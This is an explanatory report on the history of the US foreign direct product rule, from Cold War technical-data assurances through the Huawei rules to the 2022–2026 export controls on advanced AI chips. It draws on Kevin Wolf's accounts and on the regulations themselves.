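# The Foreign Direct Product Rule, from Cold War Export Controls to AI Chips

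## How the rule works and where Kevin Wolf says it came from

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends United States export law to certain goods made abroad because American technology, software or equipment went into making them. The goods need not contain American parts or pass through the United States. Since 2020, successive administrations have used the rule to control where advanced chips may go, including those that train and run artificial intelligence systems. But Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who ran export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, dates the concept to 1959.

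Suppose a company in Singapore designs a powerful AI chip and a factory in Taiwan makes it, using only parts and materials from Asia. The company still needs a licence from Washington to sell the chip to a data centre in Shanghai. US law covers the sale because chip designers use software, and chip factories use machines, that American firms supply or that others build from American know-how.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of commercial goods and "dual-use" goods (those with both civil and military applications). BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the regulations that defines their reach, calls anything they cover "subject to the EAR". That includes everything inside the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made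 goods. Shipping such an item from one foreign country to another is called a reexport, and the US rules still apply.

BIS also keeps a control list, on which every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The main entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. A D in second place stands for software, and an E for technology, meaning know-how such as designs and process instructions. The FDPR links American software or technology under a D or E code to the foreign goods made with it. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99, a category that includes most ordinary commercial goods.

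### The three questions

By August 2026 the regulations contained eleven direct product rules, one of them in three variants. To apply any of them, an exporter has to establish what the foreign item is, what US technology, software or equipment was used to make it, and where or to whom it is going. The item becomes subject to the EAR only if all three facts meet the terms of the same rule or variant.

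The second question is the hardest to answer because an item can qualify in two ways. It can be the "direct product" of listed technology or software, meaning the immediate result of using it, as a chip is of a manufacturing process. Or it can be made in a plant that is itself a direct product of listed US technology. It is enough for a "major component" of the plant to be such a product, and BIS defines that as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. In the version for AI chips, the equipment can come from a foreign manufacturer. If a Japanese firm builds an etching machine using listed American technology, the machine counts, and so do the chips that a Taiwanese factory makes with it.

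The Shanghai sale meets all three conditions. The chip is a 3A090 item, the factory relies on equipment made with US technology, and the AI-chip version applies to any destination. Other versions have different conditions. The oldest, which BIS now calls the National Security rule, covers only goods that are under national security controls, are bound for certain groups of countries, and were made with US technology for which the recipient had to sign a written assurance about its further use. The versions tied to the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, depend on who the buyer or another party to the deal is, and they apply when the seller has "knowledge" of that party's involvement.

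A separate provision, the de minimis rule, turns on what is inside a foreign product. Take a German packaging machine worth $100,000 that contains $20,000 of controlled US components. Its US content is 20 percent. For most countries, China among them, the threshold is 25 percent, so under this provision the machine can go to China outside the EAR. For Iran the threshold is 10 percent, and the same machine is subject to the EAR. Raise the US components to $30,000 and the machine is subject on its way to China as well. Take all of them out and the share is zero, which puts the machine beyond the de minimis rule altogether, though the FDPR could still cover it if the German factory built it with listed US technology. (For some goods BIS has abolished the threshold. Any amount of certain US military components, for example, brings a foreign product under the EAR when it is headed for an arms-embargoed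 country.)

Being subject to the EAR is also different from needing a licence, and BIS warns exporters not to confuse the two. An American-made office chair is subject to the EAR anywhere on earth, but as an EAR99 item it can usually be shipped without a licence. The AI chip from Taiwan is also subject to the EAR wherever it goes, but whether it needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the use. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires sellers to get licences for groups of countries that include China, and for five further countries, though some transactions qualify for an exception.

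### Wolf as a witness

As Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, Wolf worked on President Obama's export control reform, a seven-year effort to rewrite the controls on defence trade and most of those on dual-use goods. Microwave Journal, a trade magazine that interviewed him during the first Trump administration, called him the reform's "primary strategist and driving force". He said in the interview that one aim was to give foreign manufacturers less reason to "design out" US content, meaning to replace American parts in order to escape American law. To escape the FDPR, a manufacturer must also replace American tools and software. Wolf has said that some of these can be replaced at once, while others would take many years.

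He is now a partner at the law firm Akin, where he advises US semiconductor companies on complying with the EAR, according to his Akin profile page, *Kevin J. Wolf*. ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, the October 2022 interview in which he gave his history of the rule, introduced him as a lawyer for many of the firms that the new chip controls affected. Those clients are relevant when weighing his policy arguments. His view that controls imposed by one country alone tend to fail also suits American chip companies, although Congress wrote much the same thing into the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. But he praised the 2022 controls as thoughtful and likely to work in the short term, which an industry spokesman would be unlikely to volunteer. It is also hard to see how any client would benefit from the 1959 date in his history of the rule.

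### The lineage he gives

Wolf described the history of the FDPR on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. He spoke to its host, Jordan Schneider, on the weekend after BIS released its first big package of AI-chip controls, on Friday 7 October 2022. Wolf said the rule was "a concept that was originally created in 1959", and that he later added two versions while in government, one for satellites and one for military items. In August 2020, the Trump administration aimed a version at the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Wolf called this version the "grandfather" of the new chip rules. The Biden administration used the rule in key parts of its measures against Russia, and then created three more versions in the October package.

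Wolf gave this summary in an interview, and the published transcript contains a mistake. It gives an expansion of the Unverified List as the third of the new versions, but that list is not a direct product rule. It names companies whose good faith US officials have been unable to check. A little later in the interview, Wolf described controls on foreign-made goods bound for listed Chinese organisations involved in supercomputing, which do correspond to a version in the regulations. The editors may have introduced the mistake, since the words "the third" are in their square brackets, and it doesn't affect the general sequence. Still, it is a reason to use Wolf for the outline and take the details from the regulations.

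Wolf describes the Huawei rule, rather than the 1959 rule, as the model for what came after. He therefore traces the later rules to both an old legal idea, that US jurisdiction can follow technology into the goods made with it, and a recent template for using that idea against a particular target.

### Three periods of export control

Wolf places this lineage within a wider history of what export controls are for. That history, which he has told many times, has three periods.

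During the Cold War, national security in export controls largely meant containing the Soviet Union and its allies. The controls were "strategic" in Kevin Wolf's sense. The United States and its partners wanted to constrain a rival bloc's capabilities, for economic as well as military reasons, and did not limit controls to goods with a direct use in weapons.

After the Cold War, the purpose of export controls narrowed. By 1996, when the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods was established, governments had four international arrangements for agreeing on lists of items to control. They listed items because of an identifiable connection to conventional weapons, to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to missiles. In *Getting Export Controls Right, With Kevin Wolf* (2023), a podcast from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington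 think tank, Wolf explained how his office drew up its proposals each year. Officials started with a weapon system, such as a radar for military aircraft, and worked backwards to the commercial components that mattered most to it, such as certain microwave circuits that are also used in 5G networks. They then set technical thresholds for those components. Wolf said officials considered economic effects but did not grant or refuse licences to help an industry, and that their mantra was that they did not pick winners and losers.

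Wolf dates the start of the third period to around 2015, with the Made in China 2025 industrial plan, Beijing's policy of using commercial companies and technology to modernise its military, and some $150 billion of investment in Chinese semiconductors. Congress responded in the 2018 act by telling the agencies to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that the existing lists did not cover. But it never defined the national security purpose of doing so, and in Wolf's view neither did the Trump administration.

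In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Advisor, named computing-related technologies, biotech and clean tech as "force multipliers" in which American leadership was a national security imperative. Earlier policy had used a "sliding scale" to keep the United States a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Wolf concluded from this that the existence of advanced chipmaking and supercomputing in a rival country had become a threat in itself, whether or not anyone could trace a given chip to a given weapon. He noted that the speech did not mention China or announce any specific controls, which came three weeks later.

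In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee of 28 February 2023, *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls*, Wolf (2023) went through the same three periods more carefully. He distinguished the two kinds of control by distance along the supply chain. A classical control applies to items used fairly directly to make or operate a weapon. A strategic control can extend to everything further back, including the computers that engineers use to design military equipment, the chips in those computers, the machines that make the chips, and the parts that go into the machines. He also conceded that his summary oversimplified the middle period, since the United States had occasionally used strategic controls alone, notably on exports related to commercial satellites. On the ITIF podcast he had allowed for another exception, high-performance computers.

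Wolf's testimony and his ChinaTalk interview differ on when the third period acquired a clear purpose. In the interview, in October 2022, he said that the Biden administration, like its predecessor, had no clear vision until Sullivan spoke. Four months later he told the senators that the change came with the allied export controls on Russia in March 2022, and that Sullivan "further refined" it. The ITIF episode was posted in October 2023, but Wolf refers in it to a speech in "September of this year", so the conversation took place in late 2022, between the other two. In it he calls the Russia controls the first break with post-Cold War practice and the speech the next big change. His account probably changed because he had had more time to think. The later version is more persuasive, because more than thirty countries had by then agreed to withhold ordinary commercial semiconductors from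 Russia to wear down its defence industry, which is a strategic aim whether or not anyone sets it out in a speech.

Neither date fits the FDPR's history well. The Huawei rule came out in August 2020, under an administration that, by Wolf's account, had no coherent idea of what such controls were for. If he is right on both points, officials created the legal tool two years before they had a doctrine for it. Sullivan's speech then helps explain why the Biden administration wanted to keep advanced chips from China, but it explains little about why American law could apply to chips made in Taiwan.

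In *Kevin Wolf's Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*, from May 2023, Wolf called the "extraterritorial" controls of the new period novel. Since the concept dates from 1959, the most natural reading is that he meant its use had changed a great deal by 2022.

### What his recollection can support

Wolf is about as good a source as there is on which versions of the rule he wrote and what he meant them to do, how officials decided licence cases in his time, and how companies behave when the rules change. However, he got his law degree in 1992, and he says he began working on export controls as a young attorney, before Wassenaar existed. He must have learned about 1959, and about the purposes of Cold War controls generally, from documents or older colleagues. His word cannot establish what the first rule said, why its drafters wanted it, or whether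 anyone enforced it.

Other writers also date the rule to 1959. *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign-Produced Items*, Akin's note to clients about a BIS reorganisation of the rule in early 2022, puts the original in May 1959 and its modern form in April 1996. Akin is Wolf's own firm, so its note is weaker corroboration than an independent source would be. Teter (2026), in *Out of Control*, a law-journal comment critical of the rule's growth, also gives 1959 but writes that the rule targeted military products manufactured overseas. Akin's lawyers identify the original with today's National Security rule, which is essentially about dual-use goods, and say that it "evolved slightly over the decades". If the change was only slight, the two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and deciding between them requires the text of the 1959 regulation.

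## What the regulations and disputes show, 1949 to 2019

American control over foreign goods made with American know-how grew out of the Export Control Act of 1949. Congress had first given the president power over exports of militarily useful goods in 1940, as war spread in Europe, and the 1949 act extended that power into peacetime. It allowed controls because of domestic shortages, foreign policy or national security. The executive branch could decide what to control, and the courts had almost no power to review its decisions.

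In the 1950s the Commerce Department's Bureau of Foreign Commerce ran export controls. Its regulations prohibited exports of nearly all goods and "technical data", the regulations' term for know-how, unless the bureau had authorised them under a general or validated licence. A general licence was a standing permission, printed in the regulations, that exporters could use without applying. The bureau issued a validated licence to a particular exporter after reviewing an application. Its early control over foreign-made products was a condition on a general licence.

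### The allied lists and American law

Also in 1949, the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in Paris to agree on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987) described it as an informal organisation not based on a treaty. By then its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They agreed on lists of munitions, nuclear items and dual-use goods, and each government enforced the lists under its own law.

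Washington's authority over a machine that a French or Swiss firm had built from American blueprints therefore came from US regulations alone, not from CoCom. The American control list was also longer than CoCom's from the start, mostly because it included technologies in which American firms had a near monopoly. The United States also required permission for reexports, to stop these technologies from reaching the Soviet bloc through third countries. According to the National Academies, other countries accepted this requirement because they could not buy the technology elsewhere and many relied on Marshall Plan aid and American military protection.

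In 1951 Congress passed the Battle Act, under which a country that let strategic goods through to the Soviet bloc could lose its American aid. But the United States also depended on its allies. *The Department of Defense's Role in Free-World Export Licensing*, a 1988 note in the Duke Law Journal, points out that the allies could have undermined the American controls by freely exporting sensitive goods of their own, which is why the United States wanted CoCom. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, a little over two years after the end of the Soviet Union, but the American rules on foreign-made goods stayed in force.

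### The evidence for 1959

Kevin Wolf dates the foreign direct product rule to 1959, but its aim is older. In its *Briefing Pamphlet on United States Export Controls* (1955), the Department of Commerce told visiting officials from friendly countries that the United States controlled technical data to keep the Soviet bloc from obtaining American data, or "products manufactured from such data", that would add to Soviet war potential.

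This was a statement of purpose, and the department could pursue that purpose simply by refusing to let the data leave the country. In 1955 a general licence allowed exporters to send most unpublished industrial data anywhere outside the Soviet bloc and communist Asia. They needed a validated licence for data on 53 categories of goods, whatever the destination. The pamphlet's outline of these rules mentions no promise by the foreign company receiving the data. The assurances it discusses came from governments. When the United States was an important supplier of an item, it might ask a friendly country not to ship similar items to the bloc, because American supplies could otherwise free up local ones for export.

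By October 1960 the regulations did require a promise from the foreign company. On 20 October, as part of new restrictions on trade with Cuba, the bureau reissued two paragraphs of its rules on unpublished technical data. One concerned technology for processing oil and natural gas and making petrochemicals. Exporters could send it under the general licence only if the foreign importer first gave a written assurance that it did not intend to ship the data or the product of the data to the Soviet bloc, communist Asia, Poland or Cuba.

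The requirement was probably older than the amendment, because most of the changes made that day added Cuba to existing restrictions. That would be consistent with a start in 1959, but the bureau reprinted the whole paragraph without marking which words were new, so the 1960 text does not show whether the requirement already existed. The 1959 date still depends on Wolf, his colleagues at Akin and the law-journal comment, which takes its early history from a blog post by a company called WireScreen. Documents from the time show that the stated aim existed by June 1955 and the written assurance by October 1960.

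Akin's account treats the original rule as the ancestor of a control on dual-use goods, which fits the text of the early regulations much better than the law-journal comment's description of the target as military products manufactured overseas. That description looks wrong because, as the Department of Commerce explained in 1955, the State Department licensed arms and related technical data, so the commerce regulations did not apply to weapons. The processes listed in 1960 included cracking, reforming and polymerisation, which are routine in refineries and chemical plants.

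### How a written assurance worked

Suppose an American engineering company wanted in late 1960 to license its reforming process, which turns low-grade petroleum fractions into high-octane fuel and chemicals called aromatics, to an Italian refinery builder. If the company had already published the data, it could send them anywhere. If not, it would need the Italian firm's assurance before sending anything under the general licence for unpublished data, because reforming was on the list of petroleum processes.

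The assurance could be a letter or a clause in the licensing agreement that confined use of the data to permitted countries and prohibited shipment of the product to the others. Such a clause covered all transfers for as long as the agreement lasted. If the Italian firm refused to give an assurance, the American company had to apply for a validated licence and let the bureau decide. Even a signed assurance was not enough if the American company knew, or had reason to believe, that the Italian firm meant to sell the finished equipment to Romania.

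The bureau explained in a footnote how far the promise extended. The "product" of technical data was the machine, plant, process or service produced directly by using the data, not anything the machine or plant later made. In the bureau's example, a reformer was a product of the data, but the aromatics it produced were not. The Italian firm's assurance would have ruled out selling a reformer to Romania, but a refinery in Milan could have sold Romania the reformer's output without breaking any promise required by this paragraph of the regulations.

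Over the next two decades, American policy focused more on know-how. In 1976 a Defense Department task force recommended controlling design and manufacturing know-how, essential equipment and complete factories, with less attention to finished goods, and Congress endorsed the idea in 1979. The National Academies found that the written assurance was still in use in 1987, under a renamed general licence. Exporters needed this assurance before sending unpublished data related to goods on the CoCom lists or in some other sensitive categories. The recipient promised not to reexport the data, and in many cases their "direct products", to prohibited destinations without American approval.

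By then the definition of technical data covered any information that someone could use to design, make, operate or rebuild an article, including blueprints, prototypes and spoken advice. Letting a foreigner inspect American equipment could count as exporting the data, as could a conversation inside the United States. A visiting researcher at an American university might therefore have to sign an assurance too.

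The regulations of the 1980s also controlled the foreign-made products themselves, even those with no American content. In practice, this applied mainly to the kinds of goods CoCom controlled, when they were bound for the Soviet bloc or embargoed countries. The National Academies reported that the rule chiefly affected exports from industrial countries outside CoCom, and named Switzerland, Sweden, Austria, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. This was probably because exporters in CoCom members such as West Germany and Japan already needed their own governments' permission to sell the same goods. The unilateral American rule therefore usually helped to enforce the allies' shared list in places where no allied government could enforce it.

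### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The Reagan administration tried to use controls on foreign-made products for a purpose its allies did not share. The Soviet Union was building a natural gas pipeline to Western Europe, and European companies had contracts to supply equipment for it. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, the administration restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 it extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies making such equipment under American licences. One licensee, the French firm Alsthom-Atlantique, made turbine rotors to General Electric's designs.

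Allied governments told their companies to deliver the pipeline equipment. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) says the dispute led Britain and France to adopt "blocking statutes", which forbid companies on a country's territory to comply with another country's extraterritorial law. Britain had actually had such a law since 1980, and in 1982 it issued an order applying that law to the pipeline controls. A European supplier broke American law if it shipped the equipment and risked breaking its own country's law if it did not. Dresser Industries, an American manufacturer with a French subsidiary, sued the US Commerce Secretary. President Reagan lifted the restrictions in November 1982, less than five months after extending them, and the pipeline went ahead.

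The pipeline controls differed from the usual direct product control in two ways that help explain the reaction. First, they were foreign policy controls that Washington had imposed alone in response to events in Poland, and the sales were legal in the countries where the sellers were based. Second, Washington imposed them in 1982, when the European companies already had the technology and the contracts, whereas a company that signed a written assurance learned which destinations were off limits before it received the technology. Congress conceded part of the second point in 1985, when it protected existing contracts from new foreign policy controls.

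Wallerstein and Snyder think the pipeline dispute did lasting damage inside CoCom. Other members became suspicious of American motives, and often failed or refused to distinguish Washington's own foreign policy aims from the security aims they had agreed to. None of them later agreed to require permission for reexports as the United States did. The dispute was only partly to blame, since most CoCom countries had objected to extraterritorial controls for years, and Wallerstein and Snyder say that it reinforced existing opposition. But it did show that a determined ally could protect its companies, at least when the American demand had no multilateral agreement behind it.

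### A wider definition in a narrow rule

After the Cold War, the Commerce Department completely rewrote its export regulations. In *Simplification of Export Administration Regulations* (1995), the Bureau of Export Administration, now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), proposed to reverse the old presumption. The existing rules prohibited all exports that were not authorised, whereas the new ones would require a licence only in specified cases. The bureau grouped the requirements into ten "general prohibitions". The third covered foreign-made direct products, and the bureau specifically asked for public comments on it.

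In the same document, the bureau noted that the regulations already in force covered goods from a plant that was itself a direct product, as today's rules do. The bureau's predecessor had excluded nearly the same goods in 1960. In the refinery example, the control had stopped at the reformer. At some point between 1960 and 1995, officials extended it to the reformer's output, provided that the output met the rule's other conditions. Akin's description of a rule that "evolved slightly" omits this change, which was more than slight. Under the 1960 definition, an etching machine built from American designs would have counted as a direct product, but the chips that a factory made with it would not.

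Other limits still kept the rule narrow. Wolf signed an amendment to the rule on 23 July 2010, early in his time at the Commerce Department, and BIS published the amendment in the Federal Register as *Foreign Direct Products of U.S. Technology* (2010). BIS presented it as a clarification and restated the limits now found in the National Security rule. The foreign item itself had to be under national security controls, and the American technology had to be of a kind that required a written assurance.

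The assurance requirement turned the Cold War promise into a test of jurisdiction. US law covered foreign goods made with American technology only if the technology was sensitive enough for BIS to require a written assurance from the recipient. For some technology, the exporter had to submit the assurance with a licence application. For other technology, the exporter needed it to use a licence exception, the successor to the old general licence.

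Besides clarifying the rule, the 2010 amendment widened its reach. The rule had previously applied to countries of national security concern and Cuba, and the amendment extended it to all of a group made up of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. BIS made the change without a formal comment period, arguing that the rule concerned military and foreign affairs and that a delay would give the newly covered countries time to obtain goods without a licence. It expected little effect on business, because exporters of this technology rarely dealt with those countries. The Federal Register notice also records that the underlying export control statute had lapsed in August 2001, and that presidents had since kept the regulations in force under an emergency economic powers law.

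Wolf's own two versions of the rule date from 2013 and 2014, when the Obama administration's reform moved many less sensitive military items, and most commercial satellites, from the State Department's munitions controls to the Commerce Department's list. The State Department's rules had covered foreign products that used American military technology, and the two new versions preserved part of that control after the move.

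Both versions applied only when the American technology and the foreign item made with it belonged to the same category on the control list. For the military version, both had to fall under the new military entries. If a foreign company used American know-how for armoured vehicle parts to improve a farm tractor, the rule did not cover the tractor. For the satellite version, both had to fall under the spacecraft entries.

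The satellite version of the rule applied to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and to countries classed as supporting terrorism. The military version applied to all of these countries and to those that raised concerns about national security, missiles, or chemical and biological weapons.

At the end of 2019, a foreign product therefore had to be sensitive in its own right before any version of the rule could apply to it. Until the direct product rule changed in 2020, it did not stop a Taiwanese factory full of American equipment from selling Huawei an ordinary phone chip, because the chip was not under national security, military or satellite controls.

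## How the regulations since 2020 reach AI chips made abroad

BIS had put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on the Entity List in May 2019, so anything subject to the EAR needed a licence to go to them. Taiwanese phone chips were still outside the EAR, so the listing did not affect them. BIS addressed this in two steps, in May and August 2020.

### The two Huawei rules

The Huawei version of the rule took effect on 15 May 2020. According to BIS's Federal Register notice of 19 May, it kept the older versions' criterion about American technology, dropped the one about the foreign product, and replaced the destination country with a company. The rule applied only if the seller knew that the product was going to a firm marked with "footnote 1" on the Entity List, and only Huawei and its listed affiliates had that mark. BIS also widened the list of American technology that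 counted, to include entries such as 3E991, which covers electronics know-how too ordinary to require a written assurance.

The May rule still had a large gap, because it covered only products based on Huawei's designs. If Huawei's engineers used American software to lay out a chip, the design was subject to the EAR. If a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) then produced the chip on equipment derived from American technology, the chip was also subject to the EAR. But Huawei could still buy finished chips that other companies had designed.

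BIS used *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), which took effect on 17 August, to remove the design condition. The rule now covered a foundry's chips "no matter from whose design". White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions* notes the State Department's explanation that the change would stop Huawei from getting round US law with off-the-shelf chips.

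The August rule also broadened the test for Huawei's involvement. It applied if Huawei was any party to the deal, even an intermediary, or if the product would go into something that Huawei made, bought or ordered. For example, a Korean company now needed a licence from Washington to sell memory chips to an assembler in Vietnam that it knew was building phones for Huawei, provided that the Korean factory used American technology covered by the rule. BIS would normally refuse, though it promised case-by-case review for products that could support only 4G or older networks.

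### Why one machine is enough

Nearly every chip factory in the world used American technology of the kind the rule covered. After BIS dropped the test for the product and accepted ordinary technology as the link, the rule's reach over foreign-made chips depended almost entirely on the definition of a plant's "major component."

The definition covers equipment "essential" to production. When a company asked what that meant, BIS replied in August that production includes every stage from product engineering to quality assurance, and that any listed equipment involved in any of those stages is essential. A single listed inspection machine at the end of the line would therefore be enough to meet the definition.

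A modern chip goes through hundreds of steps in which machines deposit, etch, clean and measure layers of material. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are among the main suppliers of those machines. To avoid the rule, a foundry would have to remove all American machines from its production line, along with any foreign machines built with listed American technology.

BIS turned down proposals that would have softened the Huawei rule. One trade association wanted to exempt chips made with older processes, such as 28 or 65 nanometres, which had been on the market for years. Another commenter pointed out that BIS ignores small amounts of American content under the de minimis rule, but the FDPR has no such minimum. BIS did let foundries ship chips already in production on 15 May to Huawei until 14 September.

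### From one company to a class of chips

The October 2022 package extended the Huawei approach to China's advanced computing as a whole, adding three new versions of the rule. One covered 28 Chinese organisations involved in supercomputing, under a new "footnote 4". The other two did not depend on a list of companies.

The advanced computing version, which covers AI chips, brought back a test based on the product itself. BIS created the 3A090 entry on the control list for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, slightly exceeded the TPP threshold and exactly met the one for data exchange. Such chips were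 subject to the EAR when shipped to China if foreign factories made them with listed US technology or equipment. The rule also covered the production files a Chinese chip designer would send to a foundry abroad, if the designer's engineers had used listed US design software.

The supercomputer version has no product test, so it can cover even an ordinary memory chip. A foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it has the required technology link and the supplier knows that it will go into a supercomputer in China or help to build or maintain one. As with Huawei, the technology link is easy to satisfy. BIS defines a supercomputer, roughly, as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations per second within 41,600 cubic feet.

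Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections to other chips. These fell below the 600-gigabyte threshold, so Nvidia could legally sell them to China without a licence. In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed from the definition, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself for a chip to be controlled. It also added a measure of performance density (TPP divided by chip area) to stop companies from splitting one powerful chip into several smaller ones.

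The 2023 rules also extended the licence requirement and the FDPR beyond China to more than 40 other countries, most of which already raised arms-embargo or security concerns. They applied to a buyer in any country if it or its parent company was headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary in, say, Ireland.

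### One chip under three versions

In the earlier example, a Singapore company has its AI chip made in Taiwan and sells it to a data centre in Shanghai. Suppose the chip performs as well as Nvidia's H100, which can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

That is more than three times the threshold of 4,800, so the chip is a 3A090 item. (Nvidia's datasheet advertises 3,958 trillion operations, but that figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The regulations count performance without the shortcut. At 16 bits the H100 runs at half the speed, and the TPP comes out the same.)

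The designers in Singapore probably used American software, and that alone may be enough. If it is not, the foundry's equipment will be. Suppose the foundry inspects its wafers with a machine from California and etches them with a Japanese machine built from listed American technology. Either machine meets the test for a major component. The current regulations in BIS's *Part 734* apply the AI-chip version of the rule to any destination in the world, including Shanghai. The chip is therefore subject to the EAR, and the seller needs a licence because the chip is going to China.

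The other two versions give different results for the same sale.

| | National Security version | Huawei version | AI-chip version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | Must be under national security controls: **no** | Any product: **yes** | Must be a 3A090 or related item: **yes** |
| The US technology | Must be of a kind that requires a written assurance: **depends on the machine** | Listed technology, including ordinary kinds: **yes** | Listed technology, including ordinary kinds: **yes** |
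| Destination or buyer | China and certain other countries: **yes** | Huawei must be involved: **no** | Anywhere: **yes** |
| Subject to the EAR? | No | No | Yes |

The National Security version fails at the first row because BIS controls 3A090 chips under a separate heading in the regulations, "regional stability", even though officials regard them as a threat to national security. The version closest to the Cold War rule therefore does not cover the most important chips in the current controls.

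If the buyer in Shanghai is building servers for Huawei, the Huawei version of the rule covers the sale too. That version would also cover a far less powerful phone chip, which the AI-chip version would not.

### What happens to the licence application

The FDPR gives BIS the power to decide on a sale but does not determine the decision. American policy on chips for China has changed direction several times since early 2025, and none of these shifts required changing the rule that makes Taiwanese chips subject to the EAR.

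After the 2023 rules, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. Its TPP was about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls began. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 anyway and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By the end of the year, the administration had also agreed to sales of the H200, a more capable chip with the same TPP as the H100.

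BIS put the new policy into the regulations in January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial for chips like these with case-by-case review for those with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H100 and H200 but not Nvidia's newer B200. The Singapore company's chip would qualify on performance. The other conditions included independent testing in the United States. Everything inside the United States is subject to the EAR, so a Taiwanese chip tested there on its way to Shanghai is covered even without the FDPR. The FDPR's role in such a sale is to stop the seller from skipping the test by shipping directly from Taiwan.

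Chips were approved for export to China faster than they were delivered. Records released by a House committee show that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

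Part of the reason was that China required its own import licences. James reported in August that the first chips were arriving, but that companies had to keep most of the chips the US allowed them, thought to be up to 100,000 per company, outside the mainland (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

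### Two rules from January 2025

In its last days the Biden administration issued two more chip rules. One, the foundry due diligence rule, was written because foundries, which make chips from customers' design files, may not know what a chip is for or who is really behind an order. When a foundry or packaging company ships an advanced logic chip, broadly one made with a 16-nanometre process or better, BIS now presumes that it is a 3A090 chip for data centres. The company can overcome the presumption if the designer is on an approved or authorised list, or if a trusted packager confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip.

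This changed who has to prove what the product is, without adding a version of the FDPR or altering the test for American technology. An advanced chip from an unknown designer is presumed to fall under the AI-chip version until somebody shows otherwise. In practice that extends the FDPR, though in legal terms it is a rule of evidence.

The AI diffusion rule went much further and would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies and limits on most other countries. It also created a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and a version of the FDPR for weights produced abroad. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

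Morrison Foerster's lawyers point out that BIS kept some of it, including a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing and the worldwide destination scope of the AI-chip version of the FDPR, which had replaced the 2023 list of countries and headquarters. Under that scope, a Taiwanese AI chip shipped to a British company in London is subject to the EAR, though it can normally go without a licence. BIS can therefore add a licence requirement for any country or use without first extending the FDPR, and it did so in the November 2026 rule.

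### The November 2026 rule

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the rule and wrote it, which is unusual for an export regulation. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI, under an executive order.)

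Its main target is rented computing power. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could still use chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, over the internet. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power this way was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

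The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or another arms-embargoed country. Computing power is significant if the chips' combined TPP exceeds 12 million, which takes 758 chips of the H100's class at 15,832 each. That is a small installation by the standards of companies that train leading models. Sites that are linked and work as one count together towards the limit. BIS exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, and it will review applications case by case.

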